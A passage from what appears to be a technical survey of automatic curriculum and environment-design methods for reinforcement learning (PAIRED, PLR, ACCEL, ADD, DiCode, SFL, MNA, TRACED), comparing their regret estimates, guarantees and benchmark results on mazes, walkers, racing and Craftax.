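The third change replaced the learned teacher with random edits to earlier levels, as in ACCEL, but still used the gap between the two agents as the score. Students trained this way solved 50% of the test mazes. Adding one-way copying raised the figure to 79% in a separate experiment with ten runs, in which ACCEL solved 75%. The standard errors were 4 and 3 points, so the two methods roughly tied. The result is also awkward for PAIRED, because its best maze student trained on levels from a random editor, and only the antagonist was left from the original method. REPAIRED, described in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, instead keeps PAIRED's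 learned teacher and adds replay of earlier levels.

### A diffusion model guided by regret

*Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADD, a method that avoids training the level generator on a changing reward. ADD uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. The generator is trained before the student starts learning and then stays fixed. For the maze task, it was trained on ten million random mazes.

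Regret enters when the model produces a new level. A second network, called the environment critic, takes the level as input and predicts how likely the student is to earn each possible return. ADD estimates regret as the average of the best few predicted returns minus the average of all of them. Unlike the scores in earlier methods, this estimate has a gradient, so the program can calculate which small changes to a level would increase it. Each denoising step then moves the level slightly in that direction. In theory, this produces levels with probability

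p(θ) ∝ u(θ) × exp(ω × Regret(π, θ))

where u is the uniform distribution. With ω set to 0, the method reduces to domain randomization. With ω set to 2, a level with one more point of regret is about seven times as likely. Hard levels become more common this way, but other levels don't disappear.

On 12 test mazes, students trained with ADD solved 85%, compared with about 72% for ACCEL. The same diffusion model without regret guidance reached 63%, about the same as domain randomization, so the guidance accounts for the improvement. However, ACCEL uses some of its episodes only to score levels, so it made fewer policy updates than ADD. When Chung and colleagues halved ADD's training to equalize the number of updates, ADD also solved 72%.

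PAIRED solved roughly 59% of mazes in these experiments, 8% worse than domain randomization. Mediratta and colleagues reported 21% for PAIRED on a similar task. Because the two implementations differ so much, scores from separate papers are not safe to compare.

ADD also had the highest return on all six test terrains for a two-dimensional walker, with an average of 149.6. Most random terrains were too hard for the walker at first, and ADD's terrains became easier during training. Walkers trained by every other method kept earning returns of zero or less on their training terrains. This is evidence that a regret score can make levels easier when the student needs it.

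Chung and colleagues acknowledge that training may not converge and that they have no tight bound on the error in the regret estimate. Another limitation is that ADD has no antagonist. It compares the student's best returns with the student's average, so if a robot skids in the same way on every wet patch, the estimated regret there is close to zero, even when driving slowly would have worked.

The generator can also produce levels of a chosen difficulty if the critic guides it towards a particular return instead of high regret. At the hardest setting, the mazes had no path to the goal.

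### A language model that writes the levels

The generators above fill in a fixed list of parameters. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) use a large language model to write each level as a Python program. Their method, DiCode, trains agents for Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. A program can change the starting position, the equipment and some of the rules, such as how much damage a monster does.

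The language model makes a new level from a description of an existing one, the agent's success rate on that level, and a list of what the agent can currently do in the full game. It first describes the new level in words, then writes the code. About 60% of the programs run without errors, and the system discards the rest.

DiCode chooses which level to build on by *learnability* rather than regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so it is highest at 50% and zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds. A level qualifies only if the agent succeeds on it at least half the time, and less than a quarter of the time on each level already derived from it. The language model therefore builds again on levels when the ones it previously derived from them were too hard.

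The agents also needed a bonus for completing each level's goal. Without one, they collected the game's easy rewards and ignored the goal, so a low success rate did not necessarily mean that a level was too hard.

After two billion steps, DiCode's agents earned an average return of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen worlds, compared with 41.59 for the strongest alternative. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative. They also defeated two late-game enemies in 15% and 11% of episodes respectively, while agents trained with the other methods never defeated either.

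The strongest alternative to DiCode was an agent trained on the ordinary game with no teacher. Prioritized level replay and the other automatic teachers in the comparison did no better, but they could choose only the terrain layout, while DiCode could also hand out equipment and weaken monsters. When Mitsides and colleagues let the language model set only the goals, the return fell to 42.82, so most of the gain came from this extra freedom. Feedback also mattered, since without information about the agent or earlier levels, the language model's levels gave a return of 41.12, slightly worse than training with no teacher.

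DiCode took about 32 hours per run, compared with 9 for the agent without a teacher. Compiling new levels took nearly half of DiCode's time. Mitsides and colleagues suggest that the approach could use a physics simulator for robots, but they tested it only in the game. An engineer would first have to write an interface that specifies what the language model can change.

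## Replaying and editing levels: PLR and ACCEL

Random levels are easy to generate, and occasionally one suits the student. Prioritized level replay (PLR) saves such levels and gives them to the student again. It needs no trained level generator or second agent. Jiang and colleagues assume only that every level has an identifier, such as a random seed, from which the simulator can rebuild it.

### How the replay buffer works

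PLR stores levels in a buffer, along with a score for each and the number of the episode in which the student last played it. Each episode goes as follows:

1. The teacher decides at random whether to use a new level or an old one.
2. It draws a new level from the random generator, or an old one from the buffer.
3. The student plays the level with its current policy and learns from the episode.
4. The teacher scores the level afresh and notes the episode number.

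In the original method, the score is only a rough proxy for regret. It is the average absolute value of the advantage estimates over the episode. Jiang and colleagues expect these prediction errors to be largest at the edge of the student's ability. If the student always fails or always succeeds on a level, it soon learns to predict the outcome accurately, so the level scores low.

The probability of replaying level i combines its score with its *staleness*, the number of episodes since the student last played it:

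P(i) = (1 − ρ) × (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ × (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The level with the highest score has rank 1. The temperature β controls how strongly the teacher favors the top ranks. The current episode number is c, and Cᵢ is the episode in which the student last played level i. The constant ρ sets the weight of staleness.

Suppose the delivery robot's buffer holds four levels at episode 100, with β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3:

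| Level | Score | Last played | Share by rank | Share by staleness | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet patch past a blind corner | 0.90 | 98 | 88.1% | 2% | 62.3% |
| Wet patch on a straight | 0.50 | 90 | 8.7% | 10% | 9.1% |
| Dry floor with a sharp bend | 0.20 | 80 | 2.3% | 20% | 7.6% |
| Blocked door | 0.05 | 32 | 0.9% | 68% | 21.0% |

The blocked door has the lowest score but the second-highest replay probability, because its score is 68 episodes old. The student's policy has changed since then, so the score may be out of date. Once the student plays the level again, its staleness drops to almost zero.

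Using ranks also limits the effect of one extreme score, so if the top score rose from 0.9 to 9, none of the probabilities would change. With β = 1, the probabilities by rank would be much more even, at 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. Jiang and colleagues also tried making the probability proportional to the score and always picking the top level, but both tended to work worse.

When the buffer is full, a new level replaces the one with the lowest replay probability, but only if the new level has a higher score. A level that appears once in a thousand random draws can therefore give the student many episodes of practice if it gets a high score on the first visit. This matters for rare hazards and for rare levels that reveal that the student has learned the wrong goal.

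Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels per game for 25 million steps, then tested them on unseen levels. Agents trained with PLR generalized significantly better than those trained with uniform sampling in 10 of the 16 games. Combining PLR with the best earlier method, which alters the images the agent sees, raised the test return 76% above standard training. The replay rule is still used, for example in *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and in the DiCode method of Mitsides and colleagues.

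### Robust PLR trains on fewer episodes

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* changes this loop so that the student learns only from replayed levels. The student still plays new random levels, but only so that the teacher can score them. The modified method, called robust PLR or PLR⊥, also uses scores meant to be closer to regret.

The reason for the change is that original PLR in effect has two teachers. One replays high-regret levels and the other hands out random ones, and the student learns whatever earns the highest return on the mixture. That may not be the minimax regret policy. The paper proves this with an example, which looks like this with numbers filled in:

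| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Each of thousands of other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second specialist | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| First generalist | 52 | 0 | 26 |
| Second generalist | 0 | 52 | 26 |

A student that picks one of the two specialists at random has a maximum regret of 50, the lowest possible. Suppose half the training episodes are replays, split evenly between levels 1 and 2, and half are random levels. Either specialist averages 50 on the replays and almost 0 on the random levels, which is about 25 overall. Either generalist averages 26 on both. The student therefore mixes the two generalists, and its regret on level 1 is 100 − 26 = 74. If it trained only on the replays, it would choose the specialists, because they average 50 there and the generalists average 26.

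The paper also gives a general bound. If replays make up a share p of the training data, then at a Nash equilibrium the student's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable one by at most

2 × (1 − p) × (highest possible return − lowest possible return)

At p = 0.5, the bound guarantees nothing because it equals the whole range of returns, which regret can never exceed. At p = 0.95, the excess is at most a tenth of the range. Robust PLR effectively sets p to 1 for learning, so the excess is zero and the student has a minimax regret policy at equilibrium.

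This result assumes that the replaying teacher can find the levels with the highest true regret. In practice, it can only estimate regret and choose among levels that the random generator has already produced. For example, if the generator never produces a level with a wet patch behind a blind corner, the buffer will never contain such a level.

With a replay rate of 0.5, the student learns from only half of its episodes, so it needs twice as many simulated steps for the same number of policy updates. This adds substantial simulation time when training a robot policy already takes a billion steps.

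### Adding replay to PAIRED

REPAIRED replaces the random generator in robust PLR with PAIRED's learned teacher. The student and the antagonist each have their own replay buffer. When the teacher builds a new level, both agents play it without learning from it, and the teacher receives its usual reward. In the remaining episodes, each agent trains on a level from its own buffer. Both sources of levels are designed to produce high regret, so the student provably has a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium.

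*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* compared these methods on mazes adapted from the PAIRED experiments and on the car-racing game that Mediratta and colleagues later used. The maze students trained for 250 million steps on grids with up to 25 blocks and were then tested on eight harder kinds of maze. The racing car sees an image of the track from above and controls the steering, gas and brake. It trained on the same kind of simple track and then drove the same 20 copies of Formula 1 tracks, which are too intricate to draw with 12 control points. Each method had ten training runs per task.

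| Method | Mazes, mean return (0 to 1) | Formula 1 tracks, mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-maximizing teacher | 0.0 | not tested |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |
| Robust PLR, 500 million steps | 0.7 | not tested |

The racing result is stronger evidence for robust PLR than the maze result. In racing, robust PLR beat original PLR with half as many policy updates. On mazes, the difference between them is within the noise at equal simulation steps. It is statistically significant only at equal numbers of updates, which robust PLR needs 500 million steps to reach. Adding replay to PAIRED, which gives REPAIRED, improved it a great deal in both tasks, but REPAIRED still did no better than domain randomization.

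With 50 blocks instead of 25, the differences on mazes mostly disappeared. After 500 million steps, random placement and all the replay methods solved nearly all the test mazes except for two kinds, on which their results were also hard to distinguish. The paper adds that the original PAIRED experiments limited random placement to 25 blocks. When both methods could place 50, random placement did better than PAIRED, so at least part of PAIRED's original lead probably came from a weak comparison. The benefit of a teacher that chooses levels depends on how often random generation produces useful ones.

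The racing tests also included AttentionAgent, then the best published agent for the game, trained for 8.2 billion steps. A single trained copy averaged 477. It beat robust PLR on 10 of the 20 tracks, sometimes by a lot (835 to 486 on Monaco). But its return on the American track was −192, while robust PLR's lowest average on any track was 228. This is the pattern one would hope for from minimax regret. Robust PLR's worst result in ten attempts was also higher than the other methods' on many tracks.

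These results don't show that the car drove carefully. The car earned points for each new stretch of track and lost 0.1 points per step, and the episode ended if it went too far off the road. A higher return could come from braking before a bend or from steering better at full speed.

### ACCEL edits the levels it replays

Random search has no way to improve on a good level. If the student has nearly mastered a maze with one long corridor, the generator can't add a second corridor to it, and must wait for a completely new maze that happens to have two. The more parameters a level has, the longer that takes. ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore makes small random changes to the levels in the buffer:

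1. Training begins with simple levels, such as empty rooms or nearly flat ground.
2. The teacher replays a level with high estimated regret, and the student learns from it.
3. The teacher copies that level and makes a few random edits.
4. The student plays the edited copy without learning from it.
5. The copy enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.

The teacher still draws a new level now and then, which the student plays only so that the level can be scored. Because the student learns only from replayed levels, ACCEL has the same guarantee at equilibrium as robust PLR.

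The paper's main experiment uses BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that walks over two-dimensional terrain. Eight numbers describe each terrain. They are the lowest and highest values for stumps, pits and stairs, plus the number of steps and the roughness of the ground. A starting terrain might have stumps up to 0.4 units high, pits up to 0.8 wide and a roughness of 0.3. Each edit picks one of the eight numbers and raises or lowers it by a small amount. Three edits could go like this:

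1. The maximum pit width rises from 0.8 to 1.2.
2. The maximum stump height rises from 0.4 to 0.6.
3. The roughness rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

In the published settings, these three edits together make one new terrain. If the walker crosses it easily, the terrain's estimated regret is low and the teacher drops it. If the walker sometimes crosses it and sometimes falls, the value function's predictions are often wrong, so the terrain probably stays in the buffer and can become the parent of a harder one.

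Edits are as likely to make an obstacle smaller as larger, so any trend towards harder terrain comes from selection and takes many generations. The paper calls a terrain extremely challenging if its stumps reach 2.4, its pits reach 6 and its roughness reaches 4.5. Getting there from the easiest settings takes at least 30 edits in the right direction, or ten generations of three edits each. The walker trained for 30,000 policy updates, which was enough. A run on the W01-TEK quadruped has only about 120 rounds, which leaves far less time for harder terrain to evolve.

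ACCEL assumes that a small edit to a level changes its regret only a little. This is plausible for edits to the width of a pit or the friction of a wet patch, but less plausible for edits to a maze, where one extra block can close the only path to the goal.

Scoring the edited copies takes extra simulation, but in the maze experiments ACCEL needed only slightly more in total than robust PLR. ACCEL replayed levels in 80 of every 100 rounds and scored new levels in the other 20. Each replay was followed by an extra round to score the edited copy, so 80 rounds of learning took 180 rounds of simulation. Robust PLR, with its replay rate of 0.5, needed 160 for the same amount of learning. Over 20,000 policy updates, ACCEL used 369 million steps and robust PLR used 327 million.

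### Mazes, lava and the two-legged walker

On 12 test mazes, students trained with ACCEL from empty rooms solved 90%, compared with 71% for robust PLR and 62% for domain randomization. Each figure averages five training runs. ACCEL also solved 88% when it started from random mazes, so the easy start made little difference here. The edits did matter, because the success rate fell from 79% to 58% in a shorter experiment that replaced the edited copies with an equal number of new random mazes.

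The students had trained on grids 15 tiles wide. In mazes 51 tiles wide, ACCEL's students succeeded 53% of the time and robust PLR's 25%. At 101 tiles, ACCEL's rate fell to 8% and robust PLR's to 4%.

A smaller experiment had an actual hazard. The agent crossed a seven-by-seven grid in which touching lava ended the episode. Although the agents could see the whole grid, even those trained with ACCEL were far from reliable. With ten lava tiles, they scored 0.49 on average, compared with about 0.3 for those trained with robust PLR. In a harder layout designed by a human, no method scored above 0.05.

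ACCEL's lead was larger on the walker. The test terrains included a mixed obstacle course, four courses with one kind of obstacle each, and nearly flat ground. The average in the last column includes the results on nearly flat ground. Each method had ten training runs.

| Method | Mixed course | Stumps | Pits | Stairs | Rough ground | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-maximizing teacher | −44 | −65 | −79 | −3 | −1 | −6 |
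| PAIRED | −47 | −76 | −68 | −27 | −5 | −3 |
| Domain randomization | 24 | −5 | 11 | 23 | 52 | 61 |
| Robust PLR | 83 | 8 | 46 | 48 | 127 | 103 |
| ACCEL, random start | 163 | 45 | 50 | 59 | 212 | 141 |
| ACCEL, easy start | 236 | 189 | 133 | 92 | 249 | 203 |

No method achieved the return of 300 that counts as solving the mixed course. But a walker trained on that course alone for a billion steps reached only 239, so ACCEL's 236 may be close to the limit for this network and learning algorithm.

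The paper gives a likely cause for the other methods' low scores, though it did not test this separately. A fall costs the walker 100 points, so if most of the training terrain is too hard to cross, the student may learn to stay upright and not try to walk. It would look careful, but it would be overcautious, because it would do the same thing on ground it could have learned to cross.

The last two rows of the table also leave it unclear how much of ACCEL's gain comes from editing. Editing random terrains raised the average from 103 to 141, and starting from easy terrains raised it by another 62 points. The paper has no run that starts from easy terrains without editing them, so we can't tell how much robust PLR would have gained from the same start. This is the question in the title of Gilewicz and colleagues' 2026 study of quadrupeds.

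ACCEL also did better than robust PLR on new terrains that met all three thresholds for an extreme challenge, but its students crossed only 12% of them, compared with 1% for robust PLR's. POET, an earlier method that evolves terrain for the same walker, can solve some terrains of this kind, but it trains a separate specialist for each one and uses far more computation. On six of POET's hardest terrain settings, ACCEL's average success rate was between 0% and 12%.

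One weakness of editing is that the buffer can fill up with descendants of a few levels. In the lava grid, the paper traced high-regret levels back to their ancestors and found that ten starting levels had produced a larger share of them when the buffer was small and received no new random levels. Students trained on that buffer also did worse. For the delivery robot, a buffer full of slightly different wet corridors would leave little room for levels with blocked doors.

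### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust PLR, REPAIRED and ACCEL all assume that training has reached an equilibrium, but none of the papers introducing these methods proves that it will. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives the first proof that a method of this kind converges, although to something weaker than a minimax regret policy.

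Their teacher, called NCC, doesn't build levels. It has a fixed list of them and learns a probability yᵢ for each. The student and the teacher play the game

min over policies π, max over probabilities y: Σᵢ yᵢ × Regret(π, θᵢ) + α × H(y)

where H(y) = −Σᵢ yᵢ ln yᵢ is the *entropy* of the probabilities, which is highest when all levels are equally likely. Without the entropy term, the teacher's best reply is to put all the weight on the level with the most regret, and it can jump to a different level after a tiny change in the student. This is how the delivery robot came to cycle between stopping, driving fast and slowing down. With the entropy term, the best reply is a mixture in which each level's weight is proportional to exp(regret/α).

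For example, the slow delivery policy has regrets of 3 on the dry floor, 0 on the wet patch and 5 at the blocked door. With α = 2, the teacher would choose these levels 25%, 6% and 69% of the time. If the student changes slightly, these percentages also change slightly. Monette and colleagues also give the teacher a much higher learning rate than the student, so that the teacher stays close to its best response while the student slowly improves.

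The theorem states that the student will at some point during training have a policy that is nearly *stationary*. This means that the slope of its worst-case objective is below a chosen tolerance, so small changes to the policy bring almost no further improvement. Making the tolerance half as large can take 16 times as many iterations. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The list of levels is finite and never changes, episodes have a maximum length, and rewards are bounded.
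- The policy network is smooth, and the student gives every action at least a small probability.
- The teacher gives every level at least a small probability.
- The score is true regret or the negative of the return, so that the game is zero-sum.

A stationary policy can still be bad. A robot could settle on a way of driving that no small adjustment improves, even though a completely different policy would have much less regret. So this result isn't enough to apply the earlier theorem about succeeding wherever success is possible, which is about the true minimax regret policy. It also doesn't guarantee that the last policy in training is the stationary one. The entropy term changes the objective too. The student now minimizes a softened version of its largest regret, which with 4,000 levels can exceed the real value by up to about 8.3α.

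The condition on the score is the hardest to meet for a robot, because the engineer would need to know the best achievable return on every level. Monette and colleagues used three test environments, and a program can calculate that return only in the mazes. Their practical version also drops most of the other assumptions. It can swap new levels into the list, uses a standard learning algorithm instead of the simple one in the proof, and allows scores that don't make the game zero-sum. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version that produced most of their results.

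That version still did well across ten training runs per method. On mazes with up to 60 walls, NCC with true regret had a higher success rate than the earlier methods, and its lead was clearest on the hardest mazes that were still solvable. On XLand-Minigrid, a more difficult grid-world benchmark, NCC improved considerably on earlier work, but only when the teacher used learnability as the score. On the survival game Craftax, a generalized form of learnability helped NCC beat PLR. Training on the levels with the highest values of that score worked about equally well, so the learned probabilities added little there.

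Monette and colleagues also report that replay methods tend to work best when the student trains on some unfiltered random levels too. This goes against the main change in robust PLR, which removed those levels from training to obtain the guarantee at equilibrium. If real training runs stop well short of an equilibrium, the guarantee is a weak reason to give up the extra variety.

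## How regret is estimated and where the estimates fail

PAIRED uses a second agent to estimate regret, but replay methods have only the student, so they estimate regret from the student's own returns and value predictions.

### Positive value loss and MaxMC

Robust PLR and ACCEL usually rely on one of two scores. *Positive value loss* (PVL) averages the advantage estimates over an episode, with the negative ones set to zero:

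PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0)

Here T is the number of steps in the episode and Aₜ is the generalized advantage estimate at step t. PVL measures how much better the student did than its value function predicted. If the student sometimes beats its prediction, a policy that did so every time would earn more, so the student may have something left to learn. The original PLR score uses absolute values, so it also counts steps from which the student went on to do worse than predicted.

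*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) uses the student's best result so far:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

R_max is the highest return the student has earned on the level, so MaxMC measures how far the student's predictions fall below that return.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that MaxMC only works if the student receives its reward at the end of the episode. Suppose the best possible run earns 10 points, 5 of them in the first half. Halfway through a perfect run, the value function correctly predicts another 5 points, but MaxMC compares this with the full 10 and finds a shortfall of 5.

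Both scores compare the student only with itself, so they fail in the same way as ADD's estimate. They are close to zero on a wet patch where the robot always skids and its value function accounts for the skidding.

### When chance looks like regret

Random events cause the opposite error. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for a delivery and 0 for a fall, and must cross a windy walkway where a random gust knocks over any robot half the time. No policy can average more than 0.5, so a student that averages 0.5 has zero regret.

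Now let two identical agents play four episodes each, and estimate regret as PAIRED does, by subtracting the student's average return from the antagonist's best. The antagonist gets across at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, so the estimate is on average

0.9375 − 0.5 ≈ 0.44

More episodes make this worse, and with ten each, the estimate is almost 0.5. Subtracting one average from the other would give zero on average, though with more noise.

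The error can change which level the teacher picks. Suppose both agents succeed 60% of the time on a wet floor where a careful driver would always succeed. The true regret is 0.4, but the estimate is (1 − 0.4⁴) − 0.6 ≈ 0.37. The teacher would instead choose the windy walkway, where the student has nothing to learn.

MaxMC and PVL both stay positive when the outcome depends on luck. After one lucky crossing, R_max is 1, but the correct prediction before the gust is still 0.5, so MaxMC stays positive. Every later crossing also returns 0.5 more than predicted, which keeps PVL positive. Further training can't fix either score, because the student's predictions are already right.

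### Four levels and three scores

DiCode scores learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate, so it doesn't require an estimate of the best return. The first factor, p, is the chance that an episode gives the student a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much the success rate could still rise. The product is also the variance of an episode's outcome when success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

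The following table compares scores on four levels, again with 1 point for a delivery and 0 for a failure. It assumes the best policy always succeeds on the first three levels. The MaxMC column gives scores for accurate predictions, and the last column gives scores for a student that predicts 0.7 on every level because it can't tell the levels apart. Both columns cover only the first step of an episode and ignore discounting.

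| Level | Success rate | True regret | Learnability | MaxMC | PVL with a fixed prediction of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry corridor | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.285 |
| Wet patch on a straight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Wet patch past a blind corner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting levels by learnability correctly excludes the blocked door, but it also excludes the blind corner, where the student has the most to gain. The student fails every time on both levels, so its success rate is the same on each, even though only the blind corner is solvable. MaxMC doesn't distinguish them either, because R_max is 0 on both.

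With accurate predictions and λ = 1, PVL at the first step would equal learnability. The student succeeds with probability p, and each success beats the prediction by 1 − p, so the average positive surprise is p(1 − p). If a weak value function instead predicts 0.7 on every level, each success beats the prediction by 0.3, so PVL is 0.3p. PVL then scores levels by success rather than unfinished learning, and is highest on the dry corridor, which the student has almost mastered.

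### What the scores select in practice

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found much the same pattern in JaxNav, a simulated navigation task. A wheeled robot half a metre wide crosses an 11-by-11-metre map at up to 1 metre per second. It receives its own speed, the direction of the goal, and distance readings from a laser scanner with a range of 6 metres. It earns 4 points for reaching the goal, and loses 4 for a collision and 0.1 for each step within 40 cm of an obstacle.

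Rutherford and colleagues took the best student trained with PLR and MaxMC, and collected 2,500 random levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, and it rose slightly with success rate. On solvable levels in a task like this, regret is roughly 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so an accurate estimate would fall as success rate rises. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many mastered levels scored as high as useful ones. The researchers suspect that poor value predictions cause these failures, because the robot sees so little of the map.

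They also measured the levels in each method's buffer, averaged over training. The highest possible learnability is 0.25.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Random levels sampled by SFL | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
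| Levels selected by SFL | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers were hardly more useful than random ones. Each row involves a different student, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap to the last row is very large.

### Sampling for learnability

The last two rows come from Sampling for Learnability (SFL), the method that Rutherford and colleagues propose instead. With its default settings, it works as follows:

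1. The teacher generates 5,000 random levels.
2. The student plays each level for 2,000 steps without learning.
3. The teacher calculates p(1 − p) for each level and puts the 1,000 highest-scoring levels in a buffer.
4. The student trains for 50 updates, half on levels drawn from the buffer and half on new random levels.
5. The teacher discards the buffer and starts again.

For JaxNav, a smaller buffer of 100 levels and no random levels in training worked better. The extra episodes added little training time because the simulator runs thousands of copies in parallel on a graphics processor. A training run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR and 84 for robust PLR. Step 2 would take longer with a slower simulator.

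Tests on a few hand-drawn levels are a poor measure of worst-case performance, so Rutherford and colleagues designed a different test. They generated 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each trained student ten times on every level, and selected the α% on which that student did worst. They then ran the student on those levels again and reported its average success rate. The second run helps correct for levels that looked hard only through bad luck. Statisticians call this kind of worst-case average the *conditional value at risk*.

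On JaxNav with one robot, all methods did about equally well when averaged over all 10,000 levels, but SFL's students did better over a wide range of smaller α. Each method had ten training runs. SFL's students also did better at smaller α in mazes, although most methods scored about the same on the hand-drawn levels. SFL also led with four robots on one map and on the XLand-Minigrid benchmark. Tuning is unlikely to explain the JaxNav lead, since SFL had fewer tuning runs (60) than PLR (90) or ACCEL (270).

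These tests count only successes, so a better worst case need not mean a more cautious robot.

Two further experiments suggest that the score was the main weakness of the older methods. PLR and ACCEL both improved when they used learnability as the score, and SFL got worse when it used PVL instead. The exact form of the score mattered less. A version that scored all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 equally still beat the older methods, though by a smaller margin than SFL.

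Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to tasks with deterministic dynamics and a clear success or failure. This excludes tasks like the windy walkway, where random gusts keep the success rate at 50%, so learnability stays at its maximum throughout training. For tasks without a simple success or failure, they suggest using the variance of the returns instead, but random gusts produce variance too.

### Maximised negative advantage

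Mead and colleagues object that PVL and MaxMC can give a level a high score only after the student has done well on it, and students mostly do badly on hard levels. Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), identifies moments when the student loses a promising position.

Let Pₖ be the return that the student can expect at step t, judged k steps later. It consists of the rewards collected in those k steps plus the discounted prediction for the rest, so P₀ is the original prediction. Over n steps, the regret estimate is

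G = max(P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ) − Pₙ

Suppose the robot starts with a predicted return of 0.5. The prediction rises to 0.8 when the open door comes into view, but the robot then takes a corner too fast and falls, so its return is 0. Over the whole episode, G is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The advantage at the start is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so it adds nothing to PVL.

The argument for G is that the robot could have repeated the same actions to reach the promising position, and could expect 0.8 from there. If the value function is exact and the environment is deterministic, the best policy must earn at least 0.8. Neither condition holds on a real floor. When there is a gust, the same actions may not lead to the same place, so G again counts bad luck as regret.

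The full score averages G over different values of n and over all steps of the episode. Mead and colleagues then set this score to zero if the student has never solved the level, because an over-optimistic value function could otherwise give impossible levels a high score. This rule also removes the blind corner in the table above.

DEGen, a new generator paired with MNA, builds the level while the student explores it. Whenever new tiles come into the student's view, the teacher fills them in before the student moves again. For each placement, the teacher is rewarded with the part of the regret estimate that builds up before the next placement. PAIRED's teacher gets no such intermediate feedback. DEGen also never places a block that the student won't see.

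The experiments used ordinary mazes, mazes with a locked door that the agent needs a key to open, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In most random mazes with a locked door, the agent can walk around the door, so few levels require the key. The table gives the share of hand-designed test levels solved, averaged over eight training runs.

| Teacher and score | Ordinary mazes | Locked door | Sokoban |
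|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| Generator that builds the whole maze first, with MNA | 34% | 8% | not tested |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

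In the locked-door column, changing the score while keeping the same replay method raised the success rate from 3% to 84%. With either of the older scores, PLR did worse than training on random levels. PAIRED also did extremely poorly on these mazes. Its antagonist trained on the same levels as the student and rarely learned to use the key, so the estimated regret was low on levels that required it.

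MaxMC sometimes works better than MNA, however. In Sokoban, ACCEL solved 51% of the test levels with MaxMC and 21% with MNA. Mead and colleagues note that most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are hard, so a score that favors even harder ones may not help.

DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the training mazes. Trained on locked-door mazes 17 tiles wide, it solved 78% of the test levels, about the same as PLR with MNA at 77%. At 21 tiles, it solved 80%, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL. But a DEGen run took about four times as long as a PLR or ACCEL run.

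It would also be harder to use on a robot. In a maze, each tile corresponds to a known part of the student's view. Mead and colleagues acknowledge that this link is much less clear in robotics. A patch of slippery floor may not change the camera image, so the generator would need another rule for when to set its friction.

### Adding errors in predicted motion

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, keep PVL and add a second kind of prediction error. They split the regret of a single action into an error in the value estimate, a difference in immediate reward, and a difference in the value of what comes next. PVL covers only the error in the value estimate. The value of what comes next also depends on how well the student can anticipate the effects of its actions, so they train a separate network to predict the next observation:

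regret estimate = PVL + α × average error in predicting the next observation

This term could help the delivery robot. If its wheels slip where the network predicted grip, the level's score rises even if the value function doesn't yet reflect the problem. The effect may not last, since a network trained on many skids will learn to predict them. Random gusts remain unpredictable, however, so the term adds another reason to replay the windy walkway.

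TRACED also gives each level a *co-learnability* score, which estimates how much training on it helps the student on other levels. After the student trains on a level, the teacher measures how much the regret estimates of the levels replayed in the next round have fallen, and uses the average fall as the earlier level's score. This takes little compute but is crude, because every level in a training batch gets the same credit for that round. The teacher ranks levels by their regret estimate plus β times their co-learnability, and otherwise follows ACCEL.

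After 10,000 policy updates, students trained with TRACED solved 70% of 12 test mazes, 22% more in relative terms than ACCEL's students. On the two-legged walker, TRACED's students earned an average return of 90, compared with 50 for ACCEL's. Both walker figures are far below those in the original ACCEL experiments, probably in part because these runs were shorter and used a quarter as many parallel simulations.

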